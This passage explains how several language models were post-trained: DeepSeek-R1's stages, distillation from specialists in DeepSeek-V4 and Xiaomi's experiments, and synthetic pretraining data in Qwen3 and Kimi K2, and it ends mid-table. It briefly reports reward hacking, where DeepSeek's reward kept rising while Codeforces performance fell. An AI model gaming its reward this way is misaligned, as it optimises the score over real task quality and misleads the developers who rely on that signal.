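According to the supplement, DeepSeek started from V3-Base for both the cold-start fine-tuning and the second fine-tuning, in the third stage, and trained for two or three passes through the data each time. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, instead describes DeepSeek as continuing from Dev2 for the second fine-tuning. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains where the samples came from but doesn't state the starting model.

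Dev3 therefore inherited none of Dev2's weights, and everything it gained from Dev2's reinforcement learning reached it as text. This makes the third stage distillation, with a teacher and student of the same size that began from the same weights. STaR used the same design, restarting from its original model in every round.

The data for this stage held 804,745 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning samples from Dev2, mostly in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers that simple rules could not compare with the reference. Filters removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The other 200,000 or so examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and software engineering, and some came from V3's training data. For some of these 200,000, V3 also wrote reasoning to go before the answer, and people checked its accuracy.

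The examples average 5,355 tokens each and total about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of V3-Base's pretraining text. DeepSeek also trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the same examples. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on AIME, while the same base model scored 47.0% after large-scale RL without distillation.

The last stage ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek kept rule-based rewards for reasoning problems and used learned reward models to score helpfulness and safety. It used general requests and preference rewards only in the final 400 steps, because longer training against the helpfulness model led to reward hacking. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell.

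### Scores at each stage

Guo and colleagues tested the five models on 21 benchmarks, and the table shows a selection. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces test competitive programming, Aider-Polyglot tests code editing, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows exact instructions. All values are percentages except the Codeforces rating.

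| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

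Fine-tuning on a few thousand traces gave Dev1 about 70% of the improvement on AIME that R1-Zero had needed millions of attempts to make. V3-Base scored 15.6% before R1-Zero's training, and Dev1 scored 59.0%. Dev1 was still well below R1-Zero in mathematics and science, as expected from the argument about copying.

On programming benchmarks, Dev1 did worse than R1-Zero on Aider-Polyglot and on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs (39.6% against 43.2%), but it beat R1-Zero on LiveCodeBench and Codeforces before any RL of its own. The competition problems, the filtering and V3's rewriting may each have contributed to these gains, and Guo and colleagues do not separate their effects. Better formatting could also have helped, since a program that can't be extracted from the response gets no credit.

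Comparing Dev3 with Dev2 is the better test of whether a student can surpass its teacher. Dev3 scored four points higher on AIME, three points higher on CNMO, and slightly higher on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, although its score on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, fell from 95.9% to 95.4%. Dev2 generated the reasoning samples, and of these Dev3 trained only on the ones the verifier had accepted. The results fit the account of selection given earlier, but they do not isolate its effect, because Dev3 also trained on the non-reasoning examples. Dev3's much larger gain on Aider-Polyglot probably came from the added software engineering data.

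In mathematics, comparing the best systems gives less support to inheritance. R1 beat R1-Zero by 1.9 points on AIME, about half a problem on a 30-problem test. When the most common of many answers was counted, R1 scored 86.7%, the same as R1-Zero with 16 attempts. R1 scored more than nine points below R1-Zero on CNMO and more than four points below it on GPQA Diamond. A user who cared only about getting the right answer to a hard mathematics or science question might have done better with R1-Zero, which came before the rewriting and the second round of distillation.

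Several changes could explain the loss. R1's first RL stage capped responses at 32,768 tokens, half of R1-Zero's later limit. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the language reward slightly lowered coding scores, while mathematics scores held steady. The conversational style may have replaced useful habits, and R1 had to learn many tasks that were not part of R1-Zero's training. DeepSeek did not test these explanations separately on the full model.

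In programming, by contrast, R1's Codeforces rating was 585 points above R1-Zero's, and its success rate on hard LiveCodeBench problems doubled from 17% to 34%. Most of that increase was present by Dev2, so it came from the cold-start data and the first RL stage together. No comparison run shows how well V3-Base would have done at programming after RL on the same problems without R1-Zero's traces.

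Instruction following improved most visibly, from 46.6% for R1-Zero to 83.3% for R1. This largely recovered an ability of DeepSeek's existing chat model, V3, which scored 86.1% on the same test. The useful result was a model with readable output that combined most of V3's breadth with reasoning close to R1-Zero's or better.

The leading model outside DeepSeek was the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME against o1's 79.2%, and 65.9% on LiveCodeBench against 63.4%. It trailed o1 on GPQA Diamond, 71.5% to 75.7%, and was well behind on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, 30.1% to 47.0%. DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. R1 matched the absolute frontier in some kinds of reasoning but did not clearly advance it. R1-Zero had come about as close in mathematics and science without being deliberately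 trained on another model's reasoning traces.

### The cost of the two runs

The supplement gives computing time in hours on Nvidia's H800 chip, priced at $2 an hour.

| Part of the project | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1 took about 40% as much computation as R1-Zero, or 46% including the computation used to create its data. This doesn't mean a better start reduced the total computation, because R1 used traces from R1-Zero, which had to be trained first. A developer starting from V3-Base and wanting only R1 would still have had to train R1-Zero, create the data and train R1.

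If R1-Zero already existed for other reasons, its compute would not count towards R1's total, just as the teacher's did not count in the more favourable case that Busbridge and colleagues studied. The two runs would still not be comparable, because they had different aims, data, rewards and response limits. R1-Zero kept training until it was strong in mathematics and science, while R1 finished with lower scores on CNMO and GPQA Diamond. At R1-Zero's average compute per step, R1's whole budget would cover only about 4,200 RL steps, against R1-Zero's 10,400, so R1 may have used less compute simply because it trained for fewer steps.

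DeepSeek reported no second model against which to measure the saving. Such a model would have to be trained to the same scores on the same tasks, with cold-start examples from people or V3 but none from R1-Zero.

The total also leaves out DeepSeek's preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older chips. It excludes the cost of building the underlying language model too, which Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* put at about $6 million. On that figure, the reinforcement learning and distillation together cost about a twentieth as much as building the underlying model.

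### From R1 back into V3

DeepSeek used V3 to rewrite and judge the data for R1. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, V3's own training after pretraining had used reasoning data from an internal version of R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, a month before R1.

The internal R1 model's answers were accurate but often too long and badly formatted. DeepSeek therefore trained expert models for domains such as mathematics and programming on a mixture of R1's responses and ordinary ones, first with fine-tuning and then with RL. It used rejection sampling on the experts' answers to build the final training set for V3. This was an early form of the specialist training in DeepSeek's later pipeline.

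To test the method, DeepSeek used an older model, V2.5. One copy trained on short reasoning examples and another on data from the experts.

| Training data for V2.5 | LiveCodeBench | Average length | MATH-500 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | 31.1% | 718 tokens | 74.6% | 769 tokens |
| Distilled from R1-type models | 37.4% | 783 tokens | 83.2% | 1,510 tokens |

The model gained six points in programming with answers only 9% longer. It gained almost nine points in mathematics, but its answers nearly doubled in length, so some of that gain may have come from extra computation when answering. DeepSeek chose its settings for V3 to balance accuracy against length, which produced a stronger and still fairly concise chat model. V3 stayed far below R1 on hard problems, with 39.2% on AIME, so this transfer made some of the teacher's ability available with less computation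 but did not exceed it.

An internal R1 improved V3, which then edited R1-Zero's traces, judged answers and supplied general data for the released R1. The internal R1 did not affect V3-Base, which DeepSeek built before the later stages of training. V3's rewriting could have introduced patterns from earlier R1-type models, which makes it harder to tell what R1 inherited from R1-Zero alone.

DeepSeek updated both models in 2025. V3-0324, released in March, kept V3's base model and changed only the later training. In its release notes, DeepSeek credited reinforcement learning techniques taken from R1 and reported a rise on AIME from 39.6% to 59.4%. DeepSeek described reusing a method, which is different from training on R1's text.

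DeepSeek released R1-0528 in May, having used more computing power and improved algorithms after pretraining. It reported scores of 91.4% on AIME 2024 and 81.0% on GPQA Diamond, both ahead of R1-Zero, and 86.9% on CNMO, still slightly below R1-Zero's 88.1%. The model's reasoning on AIME problems averaged 23,000 tokens, up from 12,000. DeepSeek did not publish a stage-by-stage account of the update, but longer reasoning and more training are at least as plausible an explanation for the gains as better inherited data.

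### OpenAI's answers in the pretraining data

R1-Zero's results seem to show what RL can do without a teacher, unless V3-Base had already learned from the answers of OpenAI's models. In that case, R1-Zero indirectly had a teacher, and RL may only have brought out abilities that V3-Base had learned from those answers.

DeepSeek responded in the supplement to the Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). It stated that V3-Base trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added on purpose. It acknowledged that some pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers" and that the base model could have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately included such answers even in the last phase of pretraining, and that all the data for that phase came from web crawling.

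The dates support part of this defence. V3-Base's knowledge cutoff was July 2024, and OpenAI did not release its first reasoning model, o1, until September. OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning from users. Most of the OpenAI text on those pages must therefore have come from models such as GPT-4o, which scored 9.3% on AIME, or 13.4% when its most common answer out of 64 attempts was counted. V3-Base already scored 15.6% before RL, so copying answers of that quality cannot explain the 77.9% it reached afterwards.

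Text from OpenAI's models in V3-Base's training data could still have made R1-Zero's improvement during RL possible. Guo and colleagues say that V3-Base was trained on many worked solutions in mathematics and programming. This allowed it to produce plausible attempts, which RL could then select and strengthen. If some of those solutions came from OpenAI's models, so did part of R1-Zero's starting ability, though nobody has measured how much.

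DeepSeek also ran a smaller experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1. After about 10,000 RL updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. On AIME 2025, whose problems did not exist when the base model came out, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. So RL can improve reasoning without any traces from o1. However, the base model may have been trained on answers from earlier OpenAI models, which were already common on the web, and the RL-trained model scored far below R1-Zero.

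The quality of the starting model clearly mattered. In early work, DeepSeek tried RL on 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models and saw no meaningful gains on AIME. The models' responses grew longer but became repetitive. A direct test of the objection would require pretraining a base model of V3's size on text written before chatbots became popular, then applying the same RL. Based on V3's reported cost, this would take millions of dollars, and the result might be hard to interpret because the older text would also lack much ordinary human writing.

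V3-Base may also have seen the test questions during training. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or its solution, which eliminated about six million documents in mathematics alone. Paraphrased questions could still have got through, and AIME 2024 took place before the model's July cutoff. On AIME 2025, which took place after the cutoff, R1 scored 75%, close to o1's 80%. R1-Zero has no published score on that test, but it scored 88.1% on CNMO 2024, which also came after the cutoff.

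## DeepSeek-V4 and the merging of specialist models

Part of the data for DeepSeek-V3 came from expert models that each covered one domain. DeepSeek later built most of its post-training around distilling such specialists into a single student model, and several other developers adopted the design in 2026.

An alternative is mixed RL, which trains one model on problems from every domain in the same run. An update that improves programming can make the model worse at following instructions. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a 314-billion-parameter model from Motif Technologies, describes two practical difficulties: grading takes much longer in some domains than in others, and a fault in one domain can affect the rest. A program can check a mathematics answer almost at once, but Motif's agent for terminal tasks could work for up to an hour before receiving its reward.

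### Specialists as authors in DeepSeek-V3.2

To build V3.2, which it described in a December 2025 report, DeepSeek trained several specialist models from the same base model. Each covered one domain, and the domains included mathematics, programming, logical reasoning and agent tasks (using tools over many steps). The specialists then wrote training examples for the final model. This resembles the third stage of R1's training, but with several teachers instead of one.

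According to DeepSeek, the model trained on these examples performed only slightly below the specialists in their own domains, and a further stage of mixed RL effectively closed the gap. The company didn't publish the specialists' scores, so outsiders can't tell how much each stage contributed.

### What changed in V4

In 2026 DeepSeek released preview versions of two V4 models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active for each token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline much like V3.2's, except that on-policy distillation entirely replaced the mixed RL stage.

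Each specialist still begins with supervised fine-tuning on examples from its domain and continues with GRPO, the RL algorithm used for R1. DeepSeek also trained specialists to reason for different lengths by varying the penalty on long responses and the size of the context window. The merged model has three corresponding modes, one that answers directly and two that reason first.

For tasks that a simple rule can't score, DeepSeek dropped the separate reward models it had used for R1. Instead, the model being trained graded the attempts itself against written criteria, and RL improved both its grading and its answers. DeepSeek says this worked well with few human judgements. On these tasks, the specialists' progress therefore depends heavily on the model's own judgement, which may contain consistent mistakes that further training can't remove.

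More than ten specialists then taught one student. With $p$ for the student's probabilities and $q_i$ for those of specialist $i$, the student minimizes

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_i),$$

where the weight $w_i$ reflects how important the specialist is. The student writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and at each position the divergence from a specialist is

$$\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{p(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{q_i(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

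Here the student's probabilities weight this sum, whereas ordinary distillation uses the teacher's. The reversed form mainly penalizes the student for giving high probability to tokens that the teacher gives low probability. It penalizes the student less for missing one of the teacher's less likely alternatives. With a single teacher, the loss is still lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly.

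If the formula is taken literally, every specialist scores every response, so the best student would be a compromise. Suppose one specialist gives three tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another with equal weight gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The student that minimizes the formula matches their normalized geometric mean, 0.425, 0.425 and 0.15, which resembles neither specialist. DeepSeek wants the student to learn from whichever specialist fits the task, so the mathematics specialist guides it on mathematics and the programming specialist on code.

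### Why the student writes the text

When a student trains on a specialist's text, as in V3.2, it practises continuing only text that the specialist would write. When it generates text on its own, it soon writes something the specialist wouldn't, and must then continue from its own mistake without having practised doing so. This problem is called exposure bias. If the student had a 1% chance at each token of writing something the specialist never would, 95% of its 300-token responses would contain at least one such departure, and reasoning traces can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

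In on-policy distillation, the student makes its own mistakes during training, and the specialist's probabilities indicate how to continue from them. Zhang compares the method to DAgger, an older technique in which an expert gives advice on situations the learner has reached by itself. The drawback is that the specialist's probabilities may be a poor guide for text it would not have written.

The student also gets more information from each response than it would from GRPO's single advantage, because the specialist supplies a set of probabilities at every token.

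### One token, worked through

Suppose the student has written part of a solution, and only three tokens could come next.

| Next token | Student's probability $p$ | Specialist's probability $q$ | $\log(q/p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.47 |
| "but" | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.10 |
| "and" | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.69 |

The divergence at this position is

$$0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.3 \log\frac{0.3}{0.1} + 0.2 \log\frac{0.2}{0.1} \approx 0.233 \text{ nats},$$

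where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms.

A method that needs fewer computing resources scores only the token the student actually wrote. It uses $\log(q/p)$ for that token as the advantage in an ordinary RL algorithm. Writing "so" gives a signal of +0.47, which makes that token more probable, while writing "but" gives −1.10, which makes it less probable. The three signals, weighted by how often the student would write each token, average −0.233. This is the divergence with its sign reversed, so the method is correct on average.

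But any one signal may be far from that average, because the standard deviation is about 0.72, three times the size of the average. A single update can even move a token's score in the wrong direction. The next table gives the direction and relative size of the change to each token's internal score.

| Token the student wrote | How often | Change to "so" | Change to "but" | Change to "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
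| "so" | 50% | +0.24 | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| "but" | 30% | +0.55 | −0.77 | +0.22 |
| "and" | 20% | +0.35 | +0.21 | −0.55 |
| Average of the three | | +0.35 | −0.26 | −0.09 |

When the student writes "but", the update makes "but" less likely and both other tokens more likely, including "and", which the student already gives twice the probability that the specialist does. Zhang notes that a negative signal on a sampled token makes that token less likely without indicating what should replace it.

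DeepSeek found that this method gave noisy updates and often made training unstable, so it computes the sum over the whole vocabulary instead, which produces the bottom row of the table at every position. Some randomness remains because the student's response is only one of many it could have written.

### Storing the teachers' states

The whole-vocabulary sum requires the specialist's probability for each of more than 100,000 tokens, at every position in every response. Storing them all would be impractical even on disk, so DeepSeek stores the specialist's last internal state instead. A model turns this state into scores for every token by multiplying it by a fixed matrix, so the training software can rebuild the scores when it needs them.

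*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), by the Korean company Upstage, gives figures for the same technique. Each state contains 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 196,608 tokens, so storing states takes 1/48 as much space as storing a score for every token. The full scores for one small batch would have taken up about 26 gigabytes.

DeepSeek keeps the specialists' weights in shared storage and loads them when needed. It also sorts the training examples by specialist, so a chip holds only one specialist's final matrix at a time.

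DeepSeek argues that on-policy distillation avoids the losses that mixed RL and weight merging often cause, but its account of the method gives no scores for the specialists or for a version of V4 trained the old way. Comparing V4 with V3.2 doesn't isolate the effect of the new method, because V4-Pro's base model is more than twice as large and was already much better on some tests. On a verified version of SimpleQA, the factual recall test, V4-Pro's base model scored 55.2%, compared with 28.3% for V3.2's.

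### Xiaomi's comparison of merging methods

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of comparison that DeepSeek left out. The title stands for multi-teacher on-policy distillation, and most of the researchers work at the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. They started with a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B and used RL to make three specialists from it, for mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. They used the same fine-tuned model as the student.

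The last column below gives the share of the specialists' gains that each method kept, averaged over the three domains. IFBench is another test of instruction following, and the other scores are percentages.

| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | IFBench | IF-Eval | SWE-bench Verified | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.4 | 54.5 | 42.7 | 84.2 | 35.8 | 0 |
| Specialist for each domain | 54.8 | 63.7 | 78.4 | 95.5 | 51.2 | 1 |
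| On-policy distillation | 51.5 | 65.3 | 77.9 | 93.8 | 50.4 | 0.94 |
| Mixed RL | 52.7 | 63.8 | 75.0 | 94.6 | 48.8 | 0.88 |
| Task arithmetic | 49.4 | 64.0 | 78.2 | 95.8 | 48.8 | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuning on specialists' text | 51.6 | 63.4 | 81.0 | 93.4 | 45.8 | 0.82 |
| RL in one domain after another | 48.5 | 61.9 | 77.1 | 95.8 | 47.8 | 0.78 |
| Averaged weights | 47.8 | 59.6 | 53.7 | 88.8 | 39.6 | 0.33 |

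On-policy distillation kept the most of the specialists' performance overall, but its lead over mixed RL is modest. Mixed RL did better on AIME 2025 and IF-Eval, and the gap on SWE-bench Verified is eight of 500 problems, each attempted once per model. Task arithmetic, which requires no further training, also came close. It subtracts the starting model's weights from each specialist's and adds the differences back to the starting model. Its results depended heavily on the merge settings.

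Fine-tuning on the specialists' text is the V3.2 method without the RL stage that followed. It kept all the gain in instruction following but only 65% of the gain in software engineering. This result fits the argument about exposure bias because software tasks involve up to 50 rounds of interaction, though the three domains also differ in other ways.

Ma and colleagues also call their method more sample-efficient. On-policy distillation levelled off near the specialists' performance after about 25,000 samples in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, while mixed RL used 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain to approach the same level. But this count leaves out the samples used to train the specialists, which were about 175,000 each in mathematics and instruction following and 150,000 in software engineering. With those included, the distilled model took more training than the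 mixed RL model, so the experiment does not compare the two methods at equal budgets.

Xiaomi used the same pipeline for MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters. HMMT is a high-school mathematics contest, and the two τ²-Bench tests measure how well a model uses tools while helping a simulated customer.

| Test | Starting model | Specialist | Merged model | Merged minus specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
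| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | +0.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | +1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | +0.6 |
| IFBench | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 | −2.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 |
| τ²-Bench | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | +0.7 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 | +0.3 |

The merged model beat the relevant specialist on five of the seven tests, but the margins are small and come without error estimates. The largest, on HMMT, equals about half a problem in a 30-problem contest.

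The student may also have learned from more than the specialists. Zhang lists the MiMo team's work among hybrid methods, which combine a teacher's probabilities with other feedback, such as a reward for a right answer, but the objective in Ma and colleagues' account has no term for other feedback. If the MiMo-V2-Flash run did include rewards, the student received some RL of its own, and the improvement need not have come from copying.

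### A stronger teacher from another model

Ma and colleagues tested whether a developer does better with the strongest teacher available, whatever its origin. They replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at mathematics, and kept the other two specialists.

They ran the test with the one-token signal, which takes little compute, and with a version that covers the teacher's 64 most probable tokens. The 64-token version needs a correction. If the loss only sums $p \log(p/q)$ over the listed tokens, where $p$ is the student's probability for a token and $q$ is the teacher's, each term is lowest when $p$ is about 37% of $q$, so the student can reduce the loss by moving probability to tokens that are not on the list. Adding $q - p$ to each term moves the minimum to $p = q$.

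| Mathematics teacher | Signal | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 45.4 | 54.5 |
| Specialist of the same origin | Token written | 51.5 | 65.3 |
| Specialist of the same origin | 64 tokens | 51.8 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Token written | 45.6 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 64 tokens | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The student learned nothing useful from the larger model with one signal and lost its mathematical ability with the other. Before training, the student diverged from the larger model by an average of about 0.19 nats per token, compared with 0.04 from the specialist. The larger model assigned low probability to most of the tokens the student wrote, so the student received mainly negative signals. With the one-token signal, the student's output became less varied as its accuracy fell, and with the 64-token signal, training broke down at around step 18.

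In this form, then, on-policy distillation works best between closely related models, and developers can't use it to transfer ability from just any better model they have access to. The test covers only one teacher and one student, though, and preparing the student first may help. Alibaba trained small Qwen3 models on text from larger ones before using the larger ones as teachers in on-policy distillation.

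*Train4Merge* (Huang, Huang et al., 2026) provides further evidence that closeness between teacher and student matters. Huang and colleagues trained teachers from Qwen3.5-9B, some with RL and some with SFT, and distilled each into a fresh copy of the starting model. On MobileWorld, a test of operating a phone, the RL teacher scored 23.4% and the SFT teacher 22.8%, but the RL teacher's best student scored 24.2% and the SFT teacher's best student 19.9%. RL had changed the teachers' weights less than SFT had, and the student's most probable tokens came to overlap with the RL teacher's more quickly than with the SFT teacher's.

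Some of these students beat their teachers. In geometry, the RL teacher scored 84.2% and its student 91.5%. But the experiment paired RL and SFT teachers with similar scores instead of using the strongest of each kind, so a student could beat its teacher without beating the best model RL could have produced. The researchers also chose each student's best checkpoint using the same test scores they reported, which tends to inflate those scores. On MobileWorld, the student beat its RL teacher by three successes in 351 attempts.

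They also merged three RL teachers into one student, which averaged 60.0% across the three domains, compared with 58.4% for the teachers in their own domains. Picking the better of the RL and SFT teachers in each domain would also have averaged 60.0%.

### Solar Open 2, Motif 3 and Beam

Three other developers have described similar pipelines in detail. Upstage merged twelve specialists into Solar Open 2, which has 250 billion parameters. Motif Technologies used seven for Motif 3. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter model that the company Reflection built from two specialists, one for reasoning and agent tasks and the other for conversation, helpfulness and safety.

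| Model | Teachers | How developers trained the teachers | Probabilities used |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten | SFT, then RL | Whole vocabulary |
| Solar Open 2 | Twelve | SFT, then RL | Whole vocabulary |
| Motif 3 | Seven | Six with RL, one with SFT | Token written |
| Beam | Two | SFT, then RL | Whole vocabulary |

They disagree about how much of the teacher's output a student needs. Motif's software could use the whole vocabulary, but the company used only the token the student had written, a method DeepSeek considers unstable. In Xiaomi's experiments, training with the one-token signal also went smoothly when teacher and student had the same origin, and it ended slightly ahead of the 64-token version. Reflection found that computing the whole vocabulary took about as long as computing only part of it, so the extra information may add little training time for a developer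 with suitable software. The models' scores can't show which choice is better because the models differ in too many other ways.

Reflection combined the V3.2 and V4 approaches. It first fine-tuned the student on both experts' training data and on new text the experts generated, then used on-policy distillation. Fine-tuning alone did not recover both experts' performance, but Reflection found that the generated text was important for eventually matching the experts.

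Its two experts also shared some tasks, including instruction following and long documents. For each response in these tasks, the training software picked one of the two at random as the teacher. As in the earlier example with two teachers, this draws the student towards a compromise between them. Reflection wanted such a compromise for general tool use, which requires one expert's reasoning and the other's attention to instructions. It reports that the merged model broadly recovers its teachers' performance.

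Upstage used no reward for right answers during the merging stage. It therefore needed only one response per prompt, where GRPO would need a group, and it avoided the risk that the student would learn to exploit the reward. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* acknowledges that a reward could have helped the student surpass its teachers, but says the aim was to "match twelve already-strong specialists, not to out-train them". Motif also switched off rewards at this stage. Both companies compare their merged models mainly with other developers' models, which doesn't show how much of each specialist's ability the merged model kept.

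### Where the improvement comes from

In all these pipelines, the amplification happens in the specialists' RL. Reflection generated more than 100 million attempts over four weeks of RL on about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips, and says performance was still rising with more computation.

Motif trained its specialists on problems that the starting model could solve some of the time. To select them, the company had the model attempt each problem four to eight times and discarded the ones it never solved and the ones it nearly always solved.

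Distillation then gathers the gains in one model, which is much easier to run than ten. It adds less when the comparison is between the best available systems, because a developer with ten specialists could send each question to the right one and get roughly the same scores as the merged model. Among the large models, only MiMo-V2-Flash has published scores above those of its own specialists, and the margins are small. A merged model could have an advantage on work that combines several domains, such as a research task that requires mathematics, programming and a clear written report. Most of the tests above cover one domain at a time, so they would not detect this advantage.

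By DeepSeek's account, V4 did not advance the absolute frontier in reasoning. With its longest reasoning, V4-Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek puts it about three to six months behind the leading models.

A developer would have to repeat the process to pass gains from one generation to the next, using the merged model as the starting point for new specialists or to generate their training data. *DeepSeek-V4* describes one round, from base model to specialists to merged model, and does not say whether DeepSeek will train V4's successors on V4's output.

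Ma and colleagues did try a second round on the 30-billion-parameter model. They trained new specialists in mathematics and instruction following from the merged model, then distilled these specialists back into it. Each score below is the mean of the two tests in its domain.

| Model | Mathematics | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 63.4 |
| First specialists | 59.2 | 87.0 |
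| First merged model | 58.4 | 85.9 |
| Second specialists | 59.9 | 88.6 |
| Second merged model | 59.2 | 87.6 |

The second merged model improved on the first, so the loop can continue past one round, but the gains shrank quickly. First-round RL had added 9.3 points in mathematics and 23.5 in instruction following, while the second-round specialists finished only 0.7 and 1.6 points above the first-round ones. After two rounds, the merged model was level with the first mathematics specialist and slightly ahead of the first instruction-following specialist.

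## Qwen3 and training data written by earlier models

The specialist models behind DeepSeek-V4 taught a student model that had already finished pretraining. Earlier models also supply text for pretraining, in far larger amounts. The second fine-tuning of DeepSeek-R1 used about 4.3 billion tokens, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models transcribed or wrote several trillion tokens for the next generation, Qwen3.

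### From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a pretraining corpus of about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, twice the size of Qwen2.5's. To build it, Alibaba fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts images, to transcribe a large collection of PDF-like documents. Qwen2.5 then cleaned up the transcripts, which came to trillions of tokens. Qwen2.5 and its specialised mathematics and programming versions wrote trillions more tokens of textbooks, questions with answers, instructions and code snippets.

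People wrote the transcribed documents, so that part of the corpus is mostly new human text that older models made usable. Only the second part is fully synthetic. Alibaba gives no exact amounts for either. If "trillions" means at least two trillion tokens for each part, the older models wrote at least 6% of the corpus and transcribed at least another 6%. The true shares could be several times higher.

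Training had three stages. The first used over 30 trillion tokens of general text. The second used about 5 trillion higher-quality tokens, with more science, programming, reasoning and synthetic text. The third used long documents. To choose the mixture, Alibaba labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by subject, educational value and safety, and tried different combinations on small models.

According to *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025), the programming version of Qwen2.5 was itself trained partly on synthetic data, so Qwen3's inheritance from earlier models goes back more than one generation.

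The table compares base models from the two generations. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, MMLU-Pro is a harder version, SuperGPQA contains graduate-level questions, and EvalPlus tests programming. All values are percentages.

| Test | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3-235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.3 | 83.6 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 55.1 | 65.5 | 58.1 | 68.2 |
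| SuperGPQA | 33.6 | 39.8 | 36.2 | 44.1 |
| MATH | 57.7 | 61.6 | 62.1 | 71.8 |
| EvalPlus | 66.3 | 72.1 | 65.9 | 77.6 |

The largest Qwen3 base model beat Qwen2.5-72B on every test Alibaba ran, and beat the base model of DeepSeek-V3 on 14 of 15. So a model trained partly on its predecessors' writing surpassed both them and the best open base models. The 32B models improved much more on MMLU-Pro and programming than on MMLU, which fits the kinds of text that the older models wrote.

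None of this shows how much the synthetic text contributed. Qwen3 also trained on twice as many tokens as its predecessor, with a modified design and more human text on science and programming. Alibaba attributes the gains in one branch of the family to the design, the extra tokens and better training strategies. Its account of pretraining includes no scores for a model trained without the synthetic text, so readers can't compare models trained with and without it on equal budgets.

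### Rewriting against repetition in Kimi K2

The Chinese company Moonshot AI ran a more direct test for Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. Good documents on factual subjects are scarce, and a model doesn't learn everything in them from one pass. Repeating them many times brings diminishing returns and can cause overfitting, so Moonshot had a language model rewrite them instead.

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes how Moonshot prompted a model to rewrite text in different styles and from different points of view. Long documents were split into pieces, and the model rewrote each piece with the earlier ones in view, because a model rewriting a long document in one go tends to shorten it. Moonshot also compared the meaning of each rewrite with that of its source. For mathematics, it turned documents into study notes and translated material in other languages into English.

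Moonshot measured the benefit by training an early version of Kimi K2 on encyclopedia text in three ways and testing its factual recall on SimpleQA.

| Training text | Passes over the text | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.8% |
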